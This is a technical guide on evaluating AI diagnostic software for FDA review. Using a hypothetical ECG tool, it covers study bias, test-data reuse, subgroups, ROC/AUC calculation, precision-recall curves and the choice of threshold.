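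The formula assumes one recording per patient, and extra recordings from the same patient add less information than recordings from new patients. Suppose the sponsor has 322 ECGs from 161 ill patients, two from each, and the correlation between the tool's errors on the two recordings is 0.5. Those ECGs carry about as much information as single ECGs from 215 patients. Treating all 322 as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

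The sponsor can first run a cheaper precision study, recording the same patients several times, with the same or different operators and equipment, to measure how much the score varies. This doesn't need the reference standard, so the ECG tool's maker could find and fix an unstable score before paying for hundreds of ultrasound scans.

### How the choice of patients changes the results

Finding 322 patients with a weakened heart would take about 1,400 patients at the 23.2% prevalence in the earlier table, and 4,600 at 7%. Sponsors therefore often select patients instead of enrolling everyone who comes in. This table shows how that choice, and several others, usually affect the software's standalone results. "Too high" and "too low" are relative to routine use.

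| Choice | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity | Predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding typical patients with the condition | Unchanged | Unchanged | PPV too high, NPV too low |
| Leaving out difficult cases | Too high | Too high | Usually too high |
| Adding extra difficult cases | Too low | Too low | Usually too low |
| Giving the reference test mainly to patients the software flags | Wrong in either direction | Sensitivity too high, specificity too low | About right if the choice is random among positives and among negatives |
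| Using a reference standard whose errors are unrelated to the software's | Too low | One or both too low | Wrong in either direction |
| Using a reference standard that makes the same errors as the software | Usually too high | Usually too high | Usually too high |
| Using a single site or non-US data | Wrong in either direction | Wrong in either direction | Wrong in either direction |
| Reusing test data during development | Too high | One or both too high | Usually too high |

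Enrichment is the mildest of these problems. If the sponsor tests 322 ill and 322 healthy patients with a tool that has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%, the PPV in the study is 89.6%, compared with about 39% at the 7% prevalence used earlier. The sponsor can correct the PPV with a prevalence estimate from outside the study. The effect of enrichment on clinicians is harder to correct. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warns that clinicians in a reader study may notice the unusual number of ill patients and change how they read, which can also bias their AUC, sensitivity and specificity.

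Selecting patients by difficulty changes the software's measured accuracy, even when the software itself stays the same. For example, a study might include 900 patients without a weakened heart, of whom 800 are clearly healthy and 100 are borderline. If the tool correctly clears 95% of the clearly healthy patients and 50% of the borderline ones, its specificity is 90%. Leaving out the borderline patients would raise specificity to 95%, while making them half the group would lower it to 72.5%.

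For detection software, the FDA encourages stress tests, which include a high proportion of difficult cases, because they provide information about important subgroups and can require fewer patients. But they can exaggerate the software's benefit if it helps clinicians most with difficult cases. The agency advises against choosing cases according to how the software performed on them. For example, a sponsor could reasonably include more small colon polyps because doctors often miss them, but not because its software finds them easily.

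### Missing and mistaken reference results

Scanning every patient with ultrasound is expensive, and hospitals mostly scan those who seem ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a weakened heart. The tool flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. All 170 flagged patients get a scan, but only a random tenth of the other 830 do. Those 83 scans find 2 missed cases and 81 healthy patients.

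If the sponsor analyzes only the scanned patients, sensitivity is 80 of 82, or 97.6%, and specificity is 81 of 171, or 47.4%. The true figures are 80% and 90%, and this error is called verification bias. Because the sponsor knows that it scanned a random tenth of the unflagged patients, it can multiply their counts by ten and get the right estimates, though with more uncertainty than if everyone had been scanned. If doctors chose whom to scan, the sponsor cannot correct the estimates this simply. In its 2007 guidance, the FDA accepts designs that apply the reference standard to only some patients, but it recommends consulting one of its statisticians first.

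Errors in the reference standard can be just as damaging. Suppose everyone gets a scan, but the cardiologists wrongly diagnose a weakened heart in 40 of the 900 healthy patients, and the tool flags 4 of those 40. Its measured sensitivity drops from 80% (80 of 100 ill patients) to 60% (84 of 140), while its specificity stays at 90%. A larger study wouldn't help, since the cardiologists' error rate would be the same.

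The opposite can happen when the reference standard and the software rely on the same information. If specialists made the diagnosis by looking at the ECG, the same features might mislead both them and the tool, and the results would look better than they should. The 2025 draft asks sponsors to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard. When clinicians decide the diagnosis, it also asks how many there were, what qualifications they had, what they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their diagnoses varied.

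A sponsor that has compared its software with an imperfect test may recheck only the patients on whom the two disagree and correct the table of results accordingly. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and advises sponsors not to calculate sensitivity or specificity from the revised table. Any correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the software's results can only improve. The sponsor never rechecks the patients on whom both were wrong, so those errors remain.

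### One hospital, three hospitals, other countries

A model can score well by learning something irrelevant. If a hospital photographs suspected melanomas with a ruler in the picture, a model may learn to recognize the ruler. A test set from the same hospital will contain the same clue, so it won't reveal the mistake. The FDA therefore says in the 2025 draft that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data.

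The draft also says that a single test site is generally not enough and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. Testing at three large teaching hospitals could meet this suggestion and still show little about how the software performs at small community hospitals, which is why the draft also mentions different kinds of practice. Three sites also give only a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The sponsor should report each site separately, because a pooled sensitivity of 86% could come from three similar hospitals or from two good results and one bad one.

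Data from outside the United States may differ in how early doctors diagnose the disease, which patients they test and what equipment they use, and these differences could raise or lower the device's measured performance. Under the draft, the sponsor should compare the foreign patients and medical practice with those in the US. According to the draft, AI-enabled devices may also need a higher proportion of US data than other devices do, but it doesn't give a percentage.

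For a PMA based solely on foreign clinical data, 21 CFR 814.15 requires that the data be applicable to the US population and US medical practice, and that the investigators be of recognized competence. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommends similar practices for 510(k) submissions for detection software. A sponsor whose only archive is foreign should discuss the archive with the FDA before building a study around it.

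### Using the same test data again

Good test data are expensive, so a developer with a new version of its software will want to reuse the old test set. Suppose it tests ten versions on the same 322 ill patients, and every version has a true sensitivity of 86%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 89% on average, just by chance. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. But the developer can also learn from individual failures and adjust the model to fix them, which turns the test set into training data.

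The FDA discourages this in the 2022 guidance and prefers newly acquired cases for any new or retrained algorithm. If only the display has changed, for example the shape of the marks on an image, new readers who don't know the earlier results may be enough. A sponsor that still wants to reuse data has to show that doing so doesn't introduce unreasonable bias. The FDA recommends these controls:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
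- Retire cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times the sponsor can use each case.
- Keep a firewall between the assessment team and everyone else, especially the developers, who may see only summary results.
- Log every access, with the person, the test conditions and the summary results.
- Recruit new readers for each reader study.

The sponsor should also report performance separately for cases it has used before and cases it hasn't. If sensitivity is 91% on the old cases and 83% on the new ones, the developer may have tuned the software to the old ones. The confidence intervals will be wide, so a small gap is weak evidence for or against tuning.

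These recommendations formally cover only detection software in radiology. In the broader 2025 draft, the FDA asks for a description of the controls that keep test data away from development, but it is less specific about reusing test data. The firewall and the log would also be sensible for the ECG tool, and they are far easier to set up before the first test than to reconstruct afterward.

### Images the software refuses to read

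Many programs check the quality of an image or recording before analyzing it, and reject the poor ones. This can make a program look more accurate, because the ones it rejects may be the difficult ones. The 2025 draft gives the example of two hypothetical phone apps for detecting a skin disease, which use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more photos than app B.

Suppose apps A and B use the same model and receive the same 200 photos of diseased skin, 160 easy and 40 difficult. If neither app rejected any photos, the model would detect the disease in 152 of the easy photos and 20 of the difficult ones, a sensitivity of 86%. App A rejects all 40 difficult photos. App B rejects 10 of them, including 5 in which the model would have detected the disease.

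| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of diseased skin | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected as poor quality | 40 | 10 |
| Analyzed | 160 | 190 |
| Disease detected | 152 | 167 |
| Sensitivity among analyzed photos | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| Sensitivity if every rejected photo counts as a miss | 76.0% | 83.5% |

App A looks much better than app B on the analyzed photos alone, but worse when the rejected photos count as errors. The FDA recommends reporting the proportion of rejected cases and running this kind of worst-case analysis, which assumes the model would have failed on all of them. For specificity, the sponsor would count rejected photos of healthy skin as false alarms. With a goal of 80%, both apps would pass on the analyzed photos alone. In the worst case, app A's estimate would fall below the goal, and so would app B's lower confidence limit, at 77.7%.

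The worst case is deliberately harsh, because the model would have detected the disease in half of app A's rejected photos, and a user whose photo is rejected can often take another. But a patient who never gets a result doesn't benefit from the app's 95% sensitivity. The protocol should specify whether and how many times users may retake a photo, and the study should record what happened to those who never got a usable one.

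Staff can cause the same bias by cleaning up the test set by hand. The draft advises processing test data only in ways that match real use, so a sponsor shouldn't remove noisy ECGs unless the released tool would reject them too. If the ECG tool can return "indeterminate", the 2007 FDA guidance suggests calculating accuracy twice, once counting those results as positive and once counting them as negative. It also recommends reporting how many patients the sponsor planned to test, how many it tested, and how many it left out of the final analysis.

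### Planning for subgroups

Suppose the ECG tool detects 278 of 322 patients with a weakened heart. Its sensitivity is 86.3%, and the lower limit of 82.2% clears the 80% goal. But the results differ by age:

| Patients with a weakened heart | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 252 of 282 | 89.4% | 85.2% to 92.4% |
| 75 and over | 26 of 40 | 65.0% | 49.5% to 77.9% |
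| All | 278 of 322 | 86.3% | 82.2% to 89.7% |

The tool misses about a third of the older patients, but this has little effect on the overall figure because they make up only an eighth of the sample. If most of the hospital's heart failure patients are over 75, the overall figure overstates how well the tool would do there.

According to the 2025 draft, the subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data. Where relevant, they should also include user skill, device configuration and anything else that might affect performance. For the ECG tool, obvious subgroups would be the make of the ECG machine and the severity of the heart weakness. If the archive doesn't record race or another characteristic, the sponsor has to explain why the data are missing and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

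The FDA expects full statistical power in a subgroup only when the sponsor makes a specific claim about that group. If the ECG tool's maker wanted to claim at least 80% sensitivity in patients over 75, and expected 86%, it would need about 322 ill patients of that age. Several such claims would also require a correction for multiple tests. Where there is no claim, the FDA's draft recommends "reasonable numbers" in each group, enough to give meaningful results. If the tool detected 5 of 8 ill patients, for example, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 31% to 86%, too wide to be of much use. For image analyzers, section 892.2070 makes adequate subgroup numbers a binding requirement.

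Subgroup differences can also be confounded. If most of the older patients came from one hospital with old ECG machines, the table above can't separate the effect of age from that of the equipment. To avoid this, the sponsor has to arrange, before the study begins, to recruit both older and younger patients at every site. If the model really does perform worse in a subgroup, the sponsor may have to improve the model and test it on new patients, or narrow the intended use to exclude that subgroup.

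## Producing the ROC curve and the area under it

Once the sponsor has fixed its plan and collected the scores and reference results, it can draw the ROC curve with statistical software. Packages differ in how they handle ties, smoothing and repeated recordings, and these differences can change the AUC or its confidence interval. Working through a small dataset by hand shows where the differences come from.

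### A curve from nine patients

Nine patients have each had an ultrasound scan and received an ECG score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The four with a weakened heart score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five without one score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

The curve starts with a threshold above 0.9, where the tool flags nobody. The threshold then drops past one score at a time. Each ill patient it passes raises the curve by a quarter, and each healthy patient moves it a fifth to the right.

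| Threshold | Newly flagged patient | Sensitivity | 1 minus specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Ill | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Ill | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Healthy | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | Ill | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Healthy | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Healthy | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Ill | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | Healthy | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | Healthy | 1 | 1 |

Joining these points gives a staircase. The area under it is the sum of the areas of three rectangles, (0.2 × 0.50) + (0.4 × 0.75) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.80.

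Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 20 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patients with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five healthy patients, the one with 0.6 outscores four, and the one with 0.3 outscores two. That makes 16 correctly ordered pairs out of 20, or 0.80.

The count of 16 is also the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. It can also be calculated from ranks. If the nine scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the ill patients have ranks 3, 6, 8 and 9, which add up to 26. Subtracting 10, the lowest possible total for four patients, leaves 16. Medical papers often report the AUC as the "c statistic", which is the same quantity for a yes-or-no outcome, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support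 medical decisions*.

A tie counts as half a pair. If the healthy patient with 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, the count would be 16.5 and the AUC 0.825. The tool would flag both patients with 0.6 at the same threshold, so the curve would rise diagonally there. Ties are rare when software produces scores with many decimal places, but common when a clinician chooses from five categories.

### The confidence interval

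An AUC from nine patients is very uncertain. The usual formula for its interval comes from a 1988 paper by Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues, and it uses the same pairs. For each ill patient, calculate the share of healthy patients with a lower score: 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. For each healthy patient, calculate the share of ill patients with a higher score: 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.80. Their variances, each divided by the number of patients in the list, add up to the variance of the AUC:

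0.080 ÷ 4 + 0.044 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.029

The standard error is the square root of that, 0.17, so the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.33, or 0.47 to 1.13. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a common remedy is to calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back, which gives 0.33 to 0.97. Both intervals include 0.5, so the data are compatible with a tool that does no better than chance.

If the same two variances held for the 51 ill and 169 healthy patients in the earlier two-by-two table, the interval would narrow to about 0.72 to 0.88. The ill patients would account for about 86% of the remaining variance, so recruiting more healthy patients would barely narrow the interval further.

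The bootstrap estimates the confidence interval by resampling the patients, without a formula. A computer draws four patients at random from the four ill ones, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the five healthy patients, calculates the AUC, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The 95% interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor, its AUC was 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93.

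Neither method is reliable for very small groups. If a subgroup of eight patients shows perfect separation, both give an interval from 1 to 1, which wrongly suggests that the area under the curve is known exactly. The sponsor would need to use a different method for that subgroup or state that it has too few patients.

Repeated recordings from the same patient can make this interval too narrow, as they do for sensitivity. If each of the nine patients had a second ECG with the same score, a program that treated the 18 recordings as 18 patients would give a standard error of 0.11 instead of 0.17. In its 2025 draft, the FDA suggests handling such data with the bootstrap or analytic methods for clustered data.

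The bootstrap has to draw patients rather than recordings, so that all of a patient's recordings are included or left out together. The analysis plan should also specify whether the AUC describes recordings or patients, because if every recording counts equally, a patient with 50 ECGs influences the curve 50 times as much as a patient with one.

A sponsor comparing its software with another device on the same patients also has to allow for correlation between their results, because a patient who is difficult for one device is often difficult for the other. The DeLong method accounts for this correlation too, but checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap does not.

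### Stepped curves and fitted curves

The staircase is called an empirical, or nonparametric, curve because it uses only the observed scores. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve from a statistical model, most commonly the binormal model. This model assumes that the scores of ill and healthy patients each follow a normal distribution, or would after a transformation that keeps the scores in the same order.

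In the simplest version, both distributions have the same spread. *Modeling the binary Task*, a chapter in an online book, shows how such a model predicts sensitivity and specificity from its parameters. If μ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, ζ is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

specificity = Φ(ζ), sensitivity = Φ(μ − ζ), AUC = Φ(μ ÷ √2)

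An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a μ of 1.19. At a specificity of 80%, this smooth curve gives a sensitivity of 64%, whereas the staircase from the nine patients jumps from 50% to 75%. The full binormal model lets the two spreads differ, which makes it more flexible, but its curve can dip below the diagonal near one corner. That dip would mean the tool does worse than chance there, but it is usually an artifact of the model.

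The choice between joining the measured points with straight lines and fitting a binormal curve matters most when clinicians supply the scores. A radiologist looking for polyps may give no score to patients with no suspicious findings, so a large share of the patients tie at zero. Suppose a radiologist reports a finding in 70% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, always with the same confidence. The curve then has only one measured point, (0.10, 0.70). Straight lines from that point to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) give an AUC of 0.80. The equal-spread binormal curve through the same point has an AUC of 0.90.

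The data can't be used to determine which is right, because about 96% of the area under the straight lines is to the right of the only measured point, at false-positive rates the radiologist never reached. For this reason, the FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software recommends plotting the actual curves and giving results from both parametric and nonparametric analyses when possible. It also recommends checking how well each method fits the data, and it cites a 2008 paper by David Gur and colleagues on the influence of the last measured operating point.

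For software that produces hundreds of distinct scores, the two areas are usually close. If they differ by more than a few hundredths, the sponsor should look at the plot before choosing either.

### Curves for software that has to find the right place

An ordinary ROC curve has one score per patient and ignores location. If a patient has a tumor in the left lung and the software marks a harmless spot in the right one, the result counts as a true positive. Several variants of the curve fix this:

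| Curve | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | Share of ill patients flagged | Share of healthy patients flagged | The output concerns the whole patient |
| Location-specific (LROC) | Share of ill patients flagged with the right location | Share of healthy patients flagged | Each patient has at most one lesion |
| Free-response (FROC) | Share of lesions marked | False marks per image set | Patients can have several lesions |
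| Alternative free-response (AFROC) | Share of lesions marked | Share of patients with at least one false mark | Several lesions are possible, and the study needs an area between 0 and 1 |

An LROC curve can stop short of the top of the plot. If the software marks the wrong location in 15% of ill patients, its curve rises no higher than 0.85, however low the threshold is set.

The horizontal axis of an FROC curve has no fixed maximum, because software can put any number of false marks on a scan. *A Systematic Review of Deep-Learning Methods for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* reports that the average number of false marks ranged from 0.16 to 13.8 per image across 13 studies of software for detecting brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery). A lesion sensitivity of 90% would mean something very different at the two ends of that range, so an area under an FROC curve needs a stated upper limit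 on false marks.

An average also doesn't show how the false marks are distributed. Thirty false marks on 100 scans could be spread across five patients or thirty. Only 2 of the 15 studies in the aneurysm review included healthy patients and reported per-patient specificity, which was 71% in one and 6% in the other. A sponsor that reports an FROC curve should therefore also report per-patient specificity.

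All the location curves also depend on the rule for what counts as a hit. The rule might require a mark to overlap the lesion's outline, or the center of the mark to lie inside the outline. A looser rule raises the curve without any change in the software. The FDA recommends describing the rule and fixing it before the study starts.

### Where on the curve the area comes from

Two tools can have the same AUC and suit different jobs. In this invented example, each tool has one measured point, with straight lines to the corners, and both have an AUC of 0.80:

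| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured point (1 minus specificity, sensitivity) | (0.05, 0.65) | (0.35, 0.95) |
| Sensitivity at 95% specificity | 65% | 14% |
| Sensitivity at 65% specificity | 76% | 95% |

The curves cross at a specificity of about 73%. A hospital with few ultrasound appointments would want tool A, which finds most of the ill patients with few false alarms. A hospital that wants to rule out a weakened heart and can scan a third of its healthy patients would want tool B. A test comparing the AUCs would not detect a difference between the tools.

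The AUC can also rise without any change in performance at the operating point a hospital uses. Suppose a new version of tool A gives higher scores to the ill patients it used to rank lowest, so that it reaches 100% sensitivity at 40% specificity, while its curve above 50% specificity stays the same. The AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.84, but a hospital that uses the tool at 95% specificity gets the same sensitivity as before.

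One response to this problem is the partial AUC, the area under only part of the curve, such as the part where specificity is between 80% and 100%. That range is 0.2 wide, so a perfect tool has a partial AUC of 0.2, and dividing any tool's partial AUC by 0.2 gives its average sensitivity within the range. For the nine patients, the partial AUC is 0.10, which is an average sensitivity of 50%.

*Validation of radiologists’ findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software* reports AFROC curves for 3D breast ultrasound. When software checked the radiologists' findings, the full area under the curve rose from 0.823 to 0.833, which was not statistically significant. However, the curves crossed, and the partial area between 80% and 100% specificity, the range that matters for screening, rose from 0.126 to 0.142. This corresponds to an increase in average sensitivity from 63% to 71% within that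 range. The study based the range on published specificities for ultrasound screening, which is a better reason for choosing it than the appearance of the study's own curves.

Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUC, arguing that the lowest tolerable specificity depends on the prevalence and the sensitivity. For example, a tool with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 80% produces about 3 false alarms for each true one at 7% prevalence, and about 23 at 1%. A minimum specificity of 80% might therefore be sensible at 7% prevalence but far too low at 1%. Partial AUC still seems defensible as long as the sponsor justifies the range for the intended patients, reports the full AUC next to it, and fixes the range before seeing the results, since a partial AUC over a range chosen afterwards is weak evidence.

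### Rare conditions and precision-recall curves

Suppose a hospital uses a tool with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 95% to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a weakened heart. The tool correctly flags 86 of the 100 and falsely flags 495 other people. Only about 15% of the people it flags have a weakened heart, even though its point on the ROC plot, (0.05, 0.86), looks excellent.

Some researchers conclude that the ROC curve is unsuitable for rare conditions. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says the AUC can be deceptive when positives are very rare, because even many false positives, divided by a huge number of negatives, give a low false positive rate. *VAE-Inf* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that even a large improvement in finding the rare cases may barely change the AUC. Both papers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision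 (PPV) against recall (sensitivity).

The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common the condition is. One standard way to calculate it is average precision, the mean of the precisions at each ill patient's score. For the nine patients, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and their average is 0.83. If each healthy patient were replaced by ten with the same score, the last two precisions would fall to 3/13 and 4/34, and the average would fall to 0.59. The area under the ROC curve would still be 0.80, because the tool would rank patients as well as before.

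The calculation method also matters. In the second case, joining the precision-recall points with straight lines would give an area of 0.70 instead of 0.59, because the lines skip over the ten false alarms between the second and third ill patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses the stepped sum for this reason. It reports average precision with the AUC and lists the prevalence of each diagnosis, which readers need to interpret the average precision.

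Van Calster and colleagues do not consider the AUC misleading here, because it measures discrimination, whereas the precision-recall area mixes discrimination with prevalence and ignores true negatives. Ignoring true negatives may do little harm in some fields outside medicine, such as credit card fraud detection (one of the tests in *VAE-Inf*), but in a hospital a true negative is a patient who avoids an unnecessary scan.

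Van Calster and colleagues have the better argument for FDA submissions, mainly because so many test sets are enriched. Adding typical ill patients doesn't change the AUC but inflates the average precision, so a sponsor could raise the average precision just by changing the mix of patients. The critics are right that the AUC doesn't show how many flags are false, but the PPV at the threshold in use, recalculated for a realistic prevalence, shows this more directly than the area under either curve. A precision-recall plot can be a useful addition if the sponsor states the prevalence behind it.

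### What the FDA's documents say about ROC results

The appropriate ways to describe diagnostic accuracy listed in the 2007 statistical guidance include sensitivity and specificity, likelihood ratios, and ROC analysis with confidence intervals. The guidance recommends an ROC plot only if the study has established which patients have the condition, so a sponsor that has compared its software with another imperfect test has no basis for a true ROC curve. The FDA refers readers to a laboratory standard, GP10, for details of the plots.

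The 2025 draft mentions ROC measures in two places. The labeling section lists the AUC as an example metric, along with sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, likelihood ratios and the counts behind them. The list begins with "may include", so a label might follow the draft's advice without giving an AUC. The next sentence recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, so a label that does give an AUC would need an interval to follow that advice. Appendix C, on validation, contains the list of methods for continuous risk scores described earlier.

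Only the 2022 guidance on detection software states a preference about endpoints. It recommends an ROC summary measure as part of the primary analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as a secondary endpoint. The summary measure could be the full or partial area under an ROC, FROC or LROC curve. The FDA accepts that other measures may be appropriate and asks sponsors considering one to contact the agency.

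### The AUC as a primary endpoint

ROC measures are preferred because human readers can change how readily they call a scan suspicious. Suppose a radiologist's sensitivity rises from 70% to 83% with the software, while specificity falls from 90% to 80%. Both points lie on the same binormal curve, with an AUC of 0.90, so the radiologist could have achieved the same result without the software by calling more scans suspicious. Sensitivity alone would suggest that the software helped, but the AUC would be unchanged.

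*Saving Women's Lives* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2005), a report on breast cancer detection, argues in Appendix C that sensitivity and specificity can't by themselves establish how good a technology is, because they vary with what each reader chooses to call positive. It concludes that the area under the ROC curve is the best way to rank competing systems, but that claim is too strong when the curves cross.

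One argument against relying on the AUC alone is that it can miss a loss of sensitivity that matters to patients. *Visceral adipose tissue volume effect in Crohn's disease* compared CT scans of the bowel at full, half and 30% radiation exposure, in 129 patients with Crohn's disease and 127 without. As exposure was reduced, average sensitivity fell from 89% to 86% and then 84%, a significant drop (p = 0.017). The AUC went from 0.934 to 0.918 and then 0.922, which was not a significant change (p = 0.311). Specificity rose slightly, but not significantly. One possible explanation is that readers became more cautious about calling the noisier scans positive, which moved them along the ROC curve. They might recover the lost sensitivity by lowering their threshold, but until they do, each reader misses on average about six more of the 129 patients at the lowest exposure than at full exposure.

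Another weakness is the reliance on scores, since a doctor decides whether to order a test or call a patient back and doesn't normally rate suspicion from 0 to 100. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* compared the use of scores and decisions in a study of polyp detection, with and without software, on CT scans of the colon. The paper responded to what it describes as the FDA's "strong presumption in favour of using ROC AUC", and found that the study's data didn't suit the assumptions behind the ROC methods.

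The FDA's recommendations partly answer this criticism. Readers first make an explicit clinical decision, which is used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, and then give a rating consistent with it. Artificial ratings therefore don't affect the sensitivity and specificity, but the AUC still depends on the ratings. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), an FDA presentation, advises telling readers that the rating isn't a true probability and is meant to rank patients. The criticism applies much less to standalone software, which produces its scores in normal operation.

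More recent work questions both endpoints. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that the usual ways of evaluating predictions are remote from patient care. In his model, a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating one needs to know whether the probability of illness is above a threshold, which depends on the benefits and harms of treatment. The AUC includes neither that probability nor the benefits and harms. Manski also criticizes hypothesis tests for ignoring how much patients lose when a decision is wrong, so switching to sensitivity with a pass mark wouldn't satisfy him either. *Partial VOROS* (2025) proposes a measure that includes costs, precision and limits on capacity.

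Van Calster and colleagues consider the AUC essential, but they say no AUC value can establish that a model is useful. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each group, and they think the ROC plot adds little to these. For a regulator, the FDA's request for the ROC plot seems better founded than that view, because a reviewer needs the plot to spot crossing curves or an area that comes mostly from extrapolation.

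The best endpoint depends on who sets the threshold. Each radiologist has their own, and it can shift when they start using software. An ROC measure therefore makes sense as a primary endpoint, with the radiologists' actual decisions reported next to it. The ECG tool has a fixed threshold of 50, and hospitals will act on its positive or negative result. Its maker should base success on sensitivity and specificity at that threshold and use the ROC curve as supporting evidence. If each hospital could choose its own threshold, a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values would no longer cover the product's use, and there would be a stronger case for using the AUC as a primary endpoint.

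## Choosing an operating point and reporting accuracy there

The ECG tool's threshold of 50 has no justification so far, and a reviewer will want one. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks sponsors to explain how they determined any thresholds but doesn't prescribe a method.

### Fixed sensitivity, the Youden index and the costs of errors

Annalise Enterprise, which the FDA (2025) cleared in April 2025, moves chest X-rays with suspected urgent findings up a radiologist's queue. The public summary gives its accuracy for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at five thresholds. The last three columns of this table are calculated from those figures, and the last two assume 5% of patients have a pneumothorax.

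| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index | Missed cases per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 0.853 | 1.5 | 112 |
| 0.250 | 96.2% | 91.9% | 0.881 | 1.9 | 77 |
| 0.300 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 0.891 | 2.5 | 56 |
| 0.350 | 93.1% | 95.6% | 0.887 | 3.5 | 42 |
| 0.400 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 0.874 | 4.7 | 31 |

Suppose a developer had these figures from its development data and had to pick one threshold. The simplest method is to fix the sensitivity and accept whatever specificity comes with it. The developer would pick 0.300 to find at least 95% of collapsed lungs with as few false alarms as possible. If it also wanted the lower confidence limit for sensitivity to be above 95%, it would have to use 0.200, which doubles the false alarms. A hospital with little capacity for follow-up might fix the specificity instead. Either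 way, the fixed figure needs a clinical reason.

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. Here it peaks at 0.300. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. At 5% prevalence there are 19 healthy patients for each ill one, so the index treats one missed case as being as bad as 19 false alarms. At 20% prevalence it equates a missed case with 4 false alarms, and at 2% with 49. Clinicians would rarely choose these ratios on purpose, so the Youden index by itself is a weak justification for an operating point.

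The developer can make the judgment openly by putting a cost on each error. Lowering the threshold from 0.300 to 0.250 finds 0.6 more collapsed lungs per 1,000 patients and causes 21 more false alarms, or about 35 for each extra case. That is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 10 times as bad, the best of the five thresholds is 0.350, and if it is 50 times as bad, the best is 0.250. On a smooth ROC curve, the best threshold is the point where:

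slope of the curve = (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed case)

The harm from a missed case depends on what happens to the patient next. Annalise Enterprise never lowers a scan's place in the queue, so a radiologist still reads a scan with a missed finding at the usual time. If the ECG tool misses a patient's weakened heart, the patient may never get an ultrasound scan. This difference would justify a more sensitive setting for the ECG tool, even if the two products had identical ROC curves. Net benefit, a measure that belongs with calibration, is based on the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

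### Why the threshold has to come before the test

The developer should choose the threshold on development data, whatever the method. The FDA's draft divides these data into training, tuning and tuning evaluation data, and the threshold would normally come from the tuning data. Machine-learning engineers often call this step "validation". The FDA asks sponsors not to use the word that way in submissions, because for medical devices it means confirming that the device meets the requirements for its intended use.

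A developer that sets the threshold on the test data can no longer use those data to test the software's sensitivity at that threshold. Suppose the test set includes 50 ill patients, and the developer picks the highest threshold that detects 45 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90% by design, and even a tool that guessed at random could reach it by flagging nearly everyone. Thresholds chosen this way would detect 88% of new ill patients on average (45 of 51), but the true sensitivity at any one of them could easily be as low as 78% or as high as 95%.

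Picking the threshold with the highest Youden index in the test data also overstates the tool's accuracy. With 20 ill and 20 healthy patients, a tool that guesses at random will have an average index of about 0.17 at that threshold, although its true index is 0.

A threshold that gave 95% sensitivity in development may give only 84% in the test. The sponsor can't then lower the threshold and report new figures from the same patients, because the FDA's draft rules out adjusting the model in light of the test results without the agency's agreement. A sponsor that uses those results to choose a better threshold needs new patients for the next test.

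### When hospitals can change the threshold

Some products let hospitals choose among several operating points. For these, the FDA's draft recommends that the device description cover:

- who can change the setting, and what training they need
- whether the setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network
- the performance at each predefined operating point, and how the sponsor chose those points for the intended use
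- how the setting could affect users' decisions

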